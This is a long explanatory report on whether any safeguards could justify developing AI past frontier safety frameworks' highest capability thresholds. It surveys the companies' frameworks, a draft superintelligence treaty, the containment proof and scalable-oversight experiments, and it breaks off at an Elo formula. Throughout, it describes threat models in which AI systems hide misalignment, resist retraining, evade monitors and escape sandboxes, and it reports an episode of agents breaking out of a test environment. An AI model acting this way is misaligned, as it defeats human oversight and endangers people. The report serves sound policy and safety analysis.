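# Whether any safeguards could justify developing AI beyond the highest capability thresholds

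## Graduated safety levels and the question of where they end

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish frontier safety frameworks, in which they commit to testing new models for dangerous abilities and adding protections when they find one. Most of these frameworks use graduated safety levels. Each level begins at a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards than the threshold below it. A framework's top level begins at its highest threshold.

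People disagree about what a developer should do on reaching the highest threshold. One option is to keep requiring more protection as models become more dangerous. Another is a terminal halt, meaning that development must stop at the top level whatever safeguards the developer can offer. The choice matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some researchers, campaigners and lawmakers hold that no safeguard could justify building it. Others expect safeguards to improve along with the models.

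### From threshold to decision

A framework works through what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments: if a model proves to have a certain ability, the developer takes certain measures. According to the report, twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets its "High" threshold at the point where a model could give a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It measures that help against the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed baseline, each new model could pass as harmless because the previous year's was nearly as good.

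To find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The questions cover the steps from the first idea for a weapon, through acquiring and growing the material, to formulation and release. If the scores pass a mark set beforehand, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies by outsiders. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better techniques may later draw out more.

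A model at the High level needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before it goes on sale. If the misuse safeguards are missing, the model stays inside the company, but work on it can continue. OpenAI writes down each way the harm could occur, the safeguard that addresses it, how well that safeguard works, and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. The committee can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose different conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

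Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a capability threshold, so they applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution.

### Security, alignment and oversight

The word "safeguards" covers security, alignment and oversight. Security protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the systems around it against theft, misuse and unauthorised action. It is meant to stop a criminal group or a hostile state from copying the model and, increasingly, to keep the model itself out of computers that its developers have closed to it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. It should prevent harm that starts with the model, for instance when a system deceives its users or finds a way to score well in training without doing the task. Oversight means that people, or AI systems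 they trust, check what a model does and correct it, in order to catch problems that the other safeguards fail to prevent.

Oversight depends on monitorability, or how well people or their tools can follow a model's reasoning and actions to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes out its intention to cheat in its step-by-step reasoning. Such a model is easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out.

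Developers do not expect any of these safeguards to be perfect, so they combine them so that one can compensate when another fails. During training, when a model's alignment is still uncertain, OpenAI relies more heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes (closed computing environments). Once the model is in wider use, safety has to depend more on alignment.

Stacking safeguards works well when the layers fail for unrelated reasons, as a vaccine and a mask do, but less well if a single ability defeats several layers at once. OpenAI describes such an ability in its framework, where a model skilled enough at hacking to get around sandboxes and monitors could compromise the company's capacity to track every other risk. The hopeful reply is that the same progress also improves defence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon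 do most security work, including defence against other models, and that all three safeguards will therefore scale with capability. Much of the disagreement about the highest threshold is over whether to believe this forecast.

### What happens at the highest threshold

Individual companies had published frameworks since 2023, but the idea that safety levels might end in a refusal to build became a joint promise in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024), sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They would continue developing a model only if they judged that residual risk would stay below those thresholds. If no mitigation could achieve that, they promised "not to develop or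 deploy a model or system at all".

The Seoul promise forbids no ability as such. A model of any power is acceptable under it, provided that its developer judges the remaining risk low enough, and the developer does the judging. The signatories also left it to each company to say where its thresholds lie and what happens at the top. The answers differ a good deal, as the comparison by Bengio and colleagues brings out:

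| Developer | Highest threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | AI Safety Level 4 and above | No definition yet |
| Microsoft | High or Critical | Further review and mitigations |
| G42 | Level 4 | Maximum safety protocols and security |
| NVIDIA | Model risk 5 | Detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee |
| Amazon | Critical Capability Threshold | No public release without mitigations |
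| Naver | High risk | No deployment |
| Meta | Critical | Stop development |
| OpenAI | Critical | Halt development until Critical-level safeguards have a specification |

Anthropic left its highest safety levels undefined in a policy that it replaced in 2026. This is understandable, since it is hard to write rules for models that do not exist yet, but it gives outsiders nothing to hold the company to. G42 and Microsoft do address the highest levels, but they assume that strong enough safeguards will be available when needed. Of the companies in the table, only Meta and OpenAI call for stopping development itself.

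OpenAI's commitment to halt development is weaker than it first looks, because the halt can end. For biology, its Critical threshold is a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the worst known agents, or that could complete the whole engineering of a biological threat without human intervention. Once a model reaches this threshold, the company must halt further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets development resume once the standard is written. Elsewhere, the framework requires that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so the natural reading is stricter, but both readings allow development to resume. OpenAI also expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to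 rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was doing so in August 2026, with a forthcoming model, Astra, possibly already at the Critical threshold for cyberattack.

OpenAI's companion *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, comes closer to the case that worries advocates of a ban. It has exploratory tiers for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the top tier, the model outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is evading human control. The framework sets no special response for this tier, only the general rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk is unacceptable. If monitoring cannot rule out evasion, it is hard to see how anyone could show that the residual risk is acceptable, unless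 security and alignment are sufficient on their own.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are not only the result of an impossible standard.

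Their findings on the top of the scale matter more here than the totals. Measures against loss of control were the least developed, and companies mostly described research directions rather than measures. On pausing development, most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. The researchers scored documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than what it writes. They also accept that low marks may be natural in a field this young. But the wording has begun to matter legally. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a promise to consider a pause is hard to violate.

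### Four claims behind the case for a halt

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of red lines in AI partly to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which rest on the view that some risks should be prohibited rather than managed. Those bans concern weapons that states already had, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence. The claim that no safeguard is good enough for one can therefore mean at least four things. People often confuse these meanings, although they call for different policies.

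The most modest claim is that no adequate safeguard exists now, and the evidence for it is good. Developers still cannot fully prevent their models from giving instructions for crimes, according to Bengio and colleagues, and attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they did but still fairly often. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that industry leaders, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have said that companies lack adequate safeguards for the most capable systems. This claim supports a halt until adequate safeguards exist. Someone who holds only this view has no objection to graduated safety levels and could be satisfied if companies kept to them.

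The claim that no adequate safeguard could exist goes much further. Past failures cannot establish it, because a better design might still work. It needs an argument about the limits of control, for instance that people cannot govern a system whose reasoning lies far beyond their understanding. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accept a version of this argument. They think even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But they propose limits that can move as confidence in the techniques grows, which is a milder conclusion than a campaigner might draw.

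If the impossibility claim is true without qualification, more research time would not help and the right policy is a permanent ban. That ban would still need a capability threshold. Control might be impossible over a system vastly more capable than people but quite possible over one that is slightly more capable, and the claim does not specify where between the two control becomes impossible.

Another worry is that even if a good safeguard is available, it may be impossible to show that it works before building the system it is supposed to contain. Bengio and colleagues write that testing beforehand has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until release. Engineers of reactors and aircraft can largely list in advance the ways their machines fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not true of general-purpose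 AI, and that tests of what a model can do don't show whether the safeguards are adequate for the danger. Developers also can't count on learning from accidents, as aviation did, if the first serious accident is irreversible.

The policy that fits this worry is a conditional prohibition, a ban that states the conditions for lifting it. The developer then has the burden of proof and might have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence takes roughly this form, calling for a prohibition until the public supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it can proceed safely.

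Whether such a ban would ever end depends on how well evidence from weaker systems applies to stronger ones. If it applies well, developers can increase capability in small steps, testing each safeguard on the model just below the one that needs it and keeping something like graduated levels. Otherwise, nobody can meet the conditions for lifting the ban without first breaking it, and a measure that its supporters may have intended as temporary becomes permanent in practice.

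Finally, even if safeguards exist and developers can prove that they work, companies might not adopt them in time. A company that spends months on security while its rivals release new models loses ground to them. OpenAI's framework allows for this pressure. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it publicly discloses the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival. Even under these conditions, OpenAI's safeguards could weaken as its rivals' do. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has since argued for common standards because they would keep careful companies from being at a competitive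 disadvantage.

The competition claim supports rules that bind every developer, probably across borders. A halt by one cautious company does little to address it and may let a less cautious company take the lead. A general ban could serve as a stopgap while governments set up inspection and enforcement, but keeping it after that would be justified only if one of the other claims also held.

People can easily mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence for another. A campaigner who cites today's broken safeguards to support a permanent ban still has to argue that better ones are impossible. An executive who replies that alignment research is advancing quickly may be right, but that doesn't show that a company under pressure would wait for the results.

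## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the treaty drafted to prevent it

The bluntest case for a prohibition is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques and an understanding of AI like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Two months after the book came out, four of their colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that governments stop AI development well short of superintelligence and keep it stopped, possibly for decades.

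### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from how developers make AI models. They write a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights until the output scores well, rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe models as grown rather than designed. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern in the weights that goes with a certain input or output, but they can't read a model's goals and correct one they dislike. They also can't say with any certainty how it will act in a situation that differs from its training.

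Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes experiments with CoinRun, a simple video game, among its evidence for this premise. The software trained on levels where a coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the software still played skilfully but often ran to the far end anyway. The researchers had meant to teach it to collect coins, but it had learned to reach the end of the level. Its training scores could not have revealed the difference, because both goals led to the same place during training.

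In a game this is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares think it becomes lethal in a system that plans better than people do, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. Theorists call this instrumental convergence. A system whose aims were slightly off would have a reason to gain power and to stop people from switching it off, even if it didn't hate anyone. Scher and colleagues write that the system might kill people to prevent them from building a rival, or that people might die as a side effect of projects that disregard human survival.

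Most of the case for a ban depends on the claim that the first system able to overpower humanity has to be safe on the first attempt. Engineers usually make a technology reliable by watching it fail and fixing the fault. A superintelligence with the wrong aims could prevent the fix by resisting retraining, acting through computer networks and hired people faster than governments respond, and killing everyone.

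Testing weaker systems beforehand does not remove this one-attempt problem, because a weaker system faces a different choice. If it misbehaves, its developers will probably notice and retrain it, so a misaligned system that understood this would behave as well as an aligned one. The two would act differently only once they could win, after testing has ended.

### The argument as an assurance case

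Barrett and colleagues had devised a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a system well enough to approve it, and they wanted a hard example to try it on. They recast the book's argument as an assurance case, which is structured like a safety case but need not claim that something is safe. Here the top claim is that building superintelligence with current techniques causes a civilisational catastrophe. They divide it into four subclaims, all of which have to be true. They record their doubts against particular assumptions and pieces of evidence, and the table sorts these doubts by the subclaim they affect.

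| Subclaim | Content | Assessment by Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Capability rises with computing and data, and no barrier stops current techniques short of superintelligence | True enough of the past. Whether the trend will hold all the way is open |
| Unaligned | Developers can neither specify nor inspect the goals that training produces; most goals favour seeking power; nothing protects human survival by default | Experiments on wrongly learned goals used narrow systems, and researchers dispute whether they apply to language models. The claim that nobody can inspect goals needs firmer theory |
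| Overpowers | A misaligned superintelligence gains a decisive advantage and evades containment | The evidence on how it would gain leverage comes from outside peer-reviewed journals. Escapes so far look like failures of security engineering |
| Irreversible | Extinction allows no second try, and the system hides its misalignment until people have lost control | Concealment is a fair assumption, since models already show awareness of their situation and a misaligned one would gain by hiding |

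The remark about escapes refers to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Barrett and colleagues don't think the episode raised new conceptual problems, and better engineering may well prevent a repeat. But they accept that the concepts engineers use for such cases might be inadequate for a superintelligence.

The top claim requires all four subclaims to be true, so moderate doubts about each compound. If someone gives each subclaim a hypothetical 80% chance and treats them as independent, the top claim has about a 41% chance of being true, far below the certainty in the book's title. But even at 56% for each, the chance of catastrophe is still about 10%. The subclaims are probably not independent, so neither figure is an estimate, but they illustrate how confident a person would need to be to dismiss the argument.

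No experiment can settle the matter at present. Barrett and colleagues sort decisions by how well anyone can check them, from systems that engineers can test directly to systems without predecessors or mature theory, where reviewers can judge only the quality of the reasoning. They put superintelligence at the far end and suspect that nobody could dismiss all the serious objections to the book's argument. A developer trying to show that a superintelligence was safe would have the same trouble, which would be enough to stop the project if developers bore the burden of proof.

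Barrett and colleagues also point out that even if the book is right about the catastrophe, the case for a treaty requires showing that a treaty is the best way to avert it and that governments must adopt one now. They think the book argues for these two claims far less fully than for the catastrophe itself. The book's framing also leaves out disasters that weaker systems could cause, for instance through human malice or the slow erosion of institutions.

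### Replies and answers

A common reply is that each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, so developers can learn from its failures and apply the lessons to the next one. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend iterative development or gradual deployment for unprecedented systems, so that each step adds to what people understand. However, they note that this approach may require the ability to recover from a wrong step. That ability is missing in the one-attempt problem. Scher and colleagues doubt that growth will stay gradual. They think that once AI systems can do AI research, those systems might produce substantially superhuman ones within months or a few years.

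Whether this defeats the reply depends on how early a misaligned system would reveal itself. If every such system waits until it is sure of winning, developers learn little from small steps. But a system that is only nearly strong enough may misjudge its chances and act too early, and people could then survive the attempt and learn from it. More steps and better checking make such a warning more likely, and researchers can partly measure how well weaker overseers check stronger systems. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that there be no usable warning at all, and the evidence for this is thin. Their position is stronger on whether developers would act on a warning, since a company racing its rivals might see one and carry on.

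Another objection is based on how current language models behave. They learn from an enormous body of human writing, and developers then train them to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. They mostly do so, and one might expect much worse if training produced arbitrary aims. Scher and colleagues answer that the same models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts, and that users can fairly easily get them to produce what the developers tried to prevent. Developers have not solved these problems, and aligning a superintelligence would be far harder.

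The underlying disagreement is about whether an AI's good behaviour is evidence of good aims. If a misaligned system would also behave well while it was weak, its good behaviour is no such evidence. Pushed too far, this reasoning makes the premise untestable, because bad behaviour supports it and good behaviour never counts against it. But a model has to understand its situation before it can hide its aims, so good behaviour from models too simple to do so is some evidence that training instils intended values. That evidence weakens as models get better at recognising tests. A method for reading a model's aims from its weights would do much more to settle the question, but nobody has one yet. For now, it seems that trained models have picked up many intended values, but that nobody can show they have picked up enough of them for a system that people could not correct.

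Defenders of graduated safety levels can also argue that imperfect safeguards add up, as they do in aviation. Barrett and colleagues agree that protection against extinction would take strong, independent layers of defence, along with massive investment in the theories behind them. A superintelligence would strain that independence because it could search for gaps between the layers. Scher and colleagues add that even if people could eventually secure all critical computer systems, AI could attack them before the work was complete. For some threats, perhaps including biological weapons, attack may continue to take fewer resources than defence. Layered safeguards can still make sense for dangerous models that people are able to defeat, but these objections undermine the assumption that the same layers will hold against a system that can defeat all of them together.

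Yudkowsky and Soares limit their conclusion to techniques "anything remotely like" the current ones, combined with present understanding, so they do not claim that safe superintelligence is impossible. In the previous section's terms, they hold that no adequate safeguard exists now and that nobody could prove one adequate in time, which leaves room for an exception if the techniques or the understanding change. Barrett and colleagues mention one candidate, a 2026 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for a "disinterested" AI predictor that would be safe because it is honest. The book does not specify how different a technique would have to be to fall outside the claim, or who would judge.

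### Why Scher and colleagues think 10% is enough

A reader who finds the replies partly convincing will end up with a probability well below certainty, and Scher and colleagues write with such readers in mind. They report that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%. They also cite figures for outcomes that are broader than extinction and differ from one another. Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability that things turn out catastrophic. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks.

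Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. With about eight billion people alive, that means 800 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Governments already demand stringent precautions, as in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

Governments mostly license nuclear reactors instead of banning them, which complicates the comparison with AI. Scher and colleagues reject licensing for AI, arguing that nobody knows how to align advanced systems, so a licensing body would have no standard to apply. This is a good answer if the danger does lie in alignment and is that poorly understood. The use of expert estimates is more awkward, because an expert who puts extinction at 10% thinks it 90% likely that people survive, perhaps because safeguards will work. Such estimates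 support a halt as a precaution under uncertainty, which is a conditional prohibition, but they don't support the book's near-certainty of extinction.

The 10% figure is also not enough to decide on the treaty, because a government would have to know how far the treaty lowers the risk and what new dangers it creates. Scher and colleagues themselves list several drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply to the last that the current course is worse, since one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues add that a halt might delay a cure for cancer or a working fusion reactor by many years.

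### What the treaty would forbid

The agreement would centre on the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council and each hold a veto. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Other states would join over time, under economic pressure if necessary. Membership would need to be near-universal because, on the treaty's premise, a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

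Members would promise not to develop superintelligence or permit activities that materially advance towards it. The draft defines superintelligence, unusually, as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This makes one of the four subclaims, that a superintelligence could overpower people, true by definition. Nobody knows whether or when training with current techniques would produce such a system, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build one.

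The computing limits follow from the same uncertainty. Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and if the model turned out to be too powerful, there would be no second attempt. They therefore limit the size of a training run, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
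| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, monitoring, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of older models, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban begins below the size of training runs that companies had already completed. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model of 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) compared continued development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so it is sensible to brake early. Under the treaty, companies could still run existing models, and the technical body could exempt work on medicine or self-driving cars.

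The treaty would allow existing models to keep running because, as of August 2025, they did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Scher and colleagues oppose waiting to pause until later because, once a company has trained a model that can do such research, inspectors would have to watch what every large cluster of chips was working on, which is more invasive and may not be possible.

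Limits on computing require governments to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. They would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few plants make them. The sixteen-chip threshold fits the training limits because, at a realistic pace, sixteen H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster of that size or smaller could therefore do small runs but would struggle to finish a banned one.

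Chip controls alone would soon weaken, because capability also comes from better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which sixteen undeclared chips could perform in a week. A single invention can bring a faster drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own. The draft therefore restricts research into stronger training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. The restrictions follow from the premise that current techniques can reach superintelligence through either more computing or better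 algorithms, so limiting only one would not prevent it.

Verification has to be stricter than in most arms-control treaties. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty against their spread, and the world has survived. If the book is right, one hidden superintelligence would kill everyone. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show whether chips were running old models or training new ones. Operators could also declare their workloads so that inspectors could rerun them and compare the results. If a member suspected a secret data centre, the Executive Council could order an inspection, and the accused country would have to grant access within 24 hours. To enforce the research ban, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

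Only some of the treaty looks feasible to verify. Intelligence services can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000, and think finding clusters below 100 may be quite difficult, though their treaty sets the limit at sixteen. Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. The roughly 5,000 people who do technical work at the top AI companies are few enough to watch, but a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed.

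If a state went ahead anyway, other members would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage, seize or bomb the state's AI hardware, even if it had not joined the treaty. They would act beforehand because punishment could not undo the harm. The clause allowing these attacks depends more than any other on the book's argument being right. A strike on data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, and a leader who puts the risk of extinction at 10% might reasonably refuse to order the strike. Scher and colleagues expect that stating the threat openly and limiting it to hardware would make it less likely to be carried out.

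### What would end it

The treaty has no end date and is reviewed every three years. A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them unusable. After withdrawing, it could still face military action if it tried to build a superintelligence. In the paper that accompanies the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions but leave the details open to debate. The conditions are an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems, an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development cautiously. They think five years might not be enough. They would not count on AI systems to shorten the wait by doing the alignment research, since early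 ones may be neither capable nor trustworthy enough.

The proposal is therefore intended as a conditional prohibition. In a shorter version for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues present it as a way to put the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence into practice. But the Executive Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the rest of the world considered the conditions met.

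The requirement for a track record has a problem common to conditional prohibitions, since evidence from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones. During the halt, researchers could work only on models the treaty allows, so years of success might prove little. The best answer is probably that a halt should produce a different sort of knowledge, such as methods for reading and setting a system's aims and a theory of why they work. Confidence would then no longer depend on past behaviour alone, and the original complaint, that nobody can specify or inspect a model's goals, would no longer apply. But world leaders would still have to decide whether the theory held for a system nobody had built, and the monitored project on the list of conditions suggests that they would find out partly by building it.

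## Whether weaker overseers can check stronger systems: a proof and an experiment

Graduated safety levels can extend to superintelligence only if people, or AI systems they trust, can check a system more capable than themselves. Computer scientists have studied this problem through a proof, published in 2021, about whether any procedure could reliably tell harmful programs from harmless ones. In a 2025 experiment, they estimated how often weaker language models win against stronger ones.

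### What the containment proof establishes

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no one could verify that a superintelligence is harmless, even if people had sealed it off perfectly and could study it before deciding whether to let it out. Their argument rests on a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

Some computer programs finish and others run forever, for example because they are stuck in a loop. Watching a program doesn't always reveal which kind it is, since one that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, in finite time, whether any given program will stop on a given input. Turing showed that no such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then loops forever if the procedure predicts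 that it will stop, and stops if the procedure predicts that it will run forever. The procedure would be wrong about that program, so it can't always be right.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem. Suppose a detector could take any program with its input and always report correctly whether running it would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so we could use the detector to find out whether T stops. No procedure can determine this for every program, so the detector can't exist.

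The proof extends from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program on any input and could take at least one harmful action. It also defines containment strictly, as a control strategy that stops the system whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Under these assumptions, containing a superintelligence requires the impossible detector.

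The proof shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will cause harm. It leaves open whether people can check a particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the halting problem doesn't rule out predicting some programs, and that approximate methods might make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero.

The remaining errors can also be limited to blocking harmless programs. The strict definition requires the detector to pass every harmless program and block every harmful one. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious checker that approves only the programs it can prove harmless and blocks the rest. Such a checker would block many harmless programs, which would make it less useful but not less safe.

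The same reasoning applies to capability thresholds. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do, and Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. But developers test one model at a time. If a developer fails to notice that a model has crossed a threshold, the likely reason is that its tests failed to draw out an ability, and that problem doesn't depend on Rice's theorem.

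### Building only what people can prove safe

Much of the popular coverage presented the paper as showing that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. In February 2021 researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. It accepts the theorem but denies that it makes safe AI impossible, because engineers choose which programs to write and so don't have to check arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Programmers have similarly proved that an operating system does what it should, and they can write code in ways that make such proofs easier.

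The disagreement is over the assumption that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER answers that engineers could design it not to, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation too, but that doesn't make people unpredictable in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues had considered this kind of restriction. Formal verification (proving that software meets a specification) has worked for narrow classes of program, such as train scheduling, but they think a system meant to tackle epidemics, poverty and climate change can't be so narrow.

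Neither side demonstrates its view of how narrow a useful superintelligence could be. But CSER's logic is right, because the impossibility result applies only to a checker that has to handle every program, and a developer can decline to build whatever its checker can't handle. This offers little reassurance about today's models, which developers train without designing them so that their safety can be proved. CSER itself warns that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

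Systems that change after inspection are harder to check. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the argument of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He reasons that permanent safety means keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while the system modifies itself and can store parts of its code elsewhere. The perpetual motion comparison is only an analogy, and people don't require any other machine to go a century without a bug.

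His point about self-modification doesn't depend on the analogy. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a safety certificate has to be recomputed each time the system changes, and no general method can do this before the change, when people have to decide whether to permit it. If they check afterwards, the altered system will be acting in the meantime. This argument too is about general methods, so a developer could still require a separate proof for each change, but it could then progress only as fast as it obtained the proofs.

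"Guaranteed safe AI" is the most ambitious attempt to follow the route that CSER describes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, calls for a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an inspectable proof that the AI meets the specification within that model. Above certain risk or capability thresholds, Dalrymple and colleagues would make developers responsible for providing such guarantees, as operators of critical infrastructure have to meet high safety standards. This rule would prohibit development beyond those thresholds unless developers met an unusually clear condition.

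A guarantee of this kind is only as reliable as its model of the world. An engineer needs some physics to prove that a robot arm never exceeds a certain force, but would need a trustworthy model of people, markets and governments to prove that a general-purpose system never causes a catastrophe. As of October 2026, no leading developer appears to have published such a guarantee for a general-purpose model.

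Researchers have made more progress on narrower guarantees. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method with formal guarantees for supervising AI agents in use. It relies partly on conformal methods, which typically use past cases to limit how often a procedure errs, so the guarantee can weaken if new cases are unlike the old ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol in which a person accepts a stronger model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a bounded chance of letting a false claim through. If each check independently missed a false claim half the time, twenty checks would all miss it about once in a million.

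A weak overseer can reliably check a much stronger system's answer when it breaks down into parts the overseer can test. It's much less clear that this works for a judgement that doesn't break down that way, such as whether a new model's aims are good.

### Oversight as a rated contest

Where proof is out of reach, researchers can still measure how often oversight works. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set up four games between language models to do so. In each game one player, the Guard, tries to keep control, and another, the Houdini, tries to defeat it. The researchers, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, paired about fifteen models with one another in both roles and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

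1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

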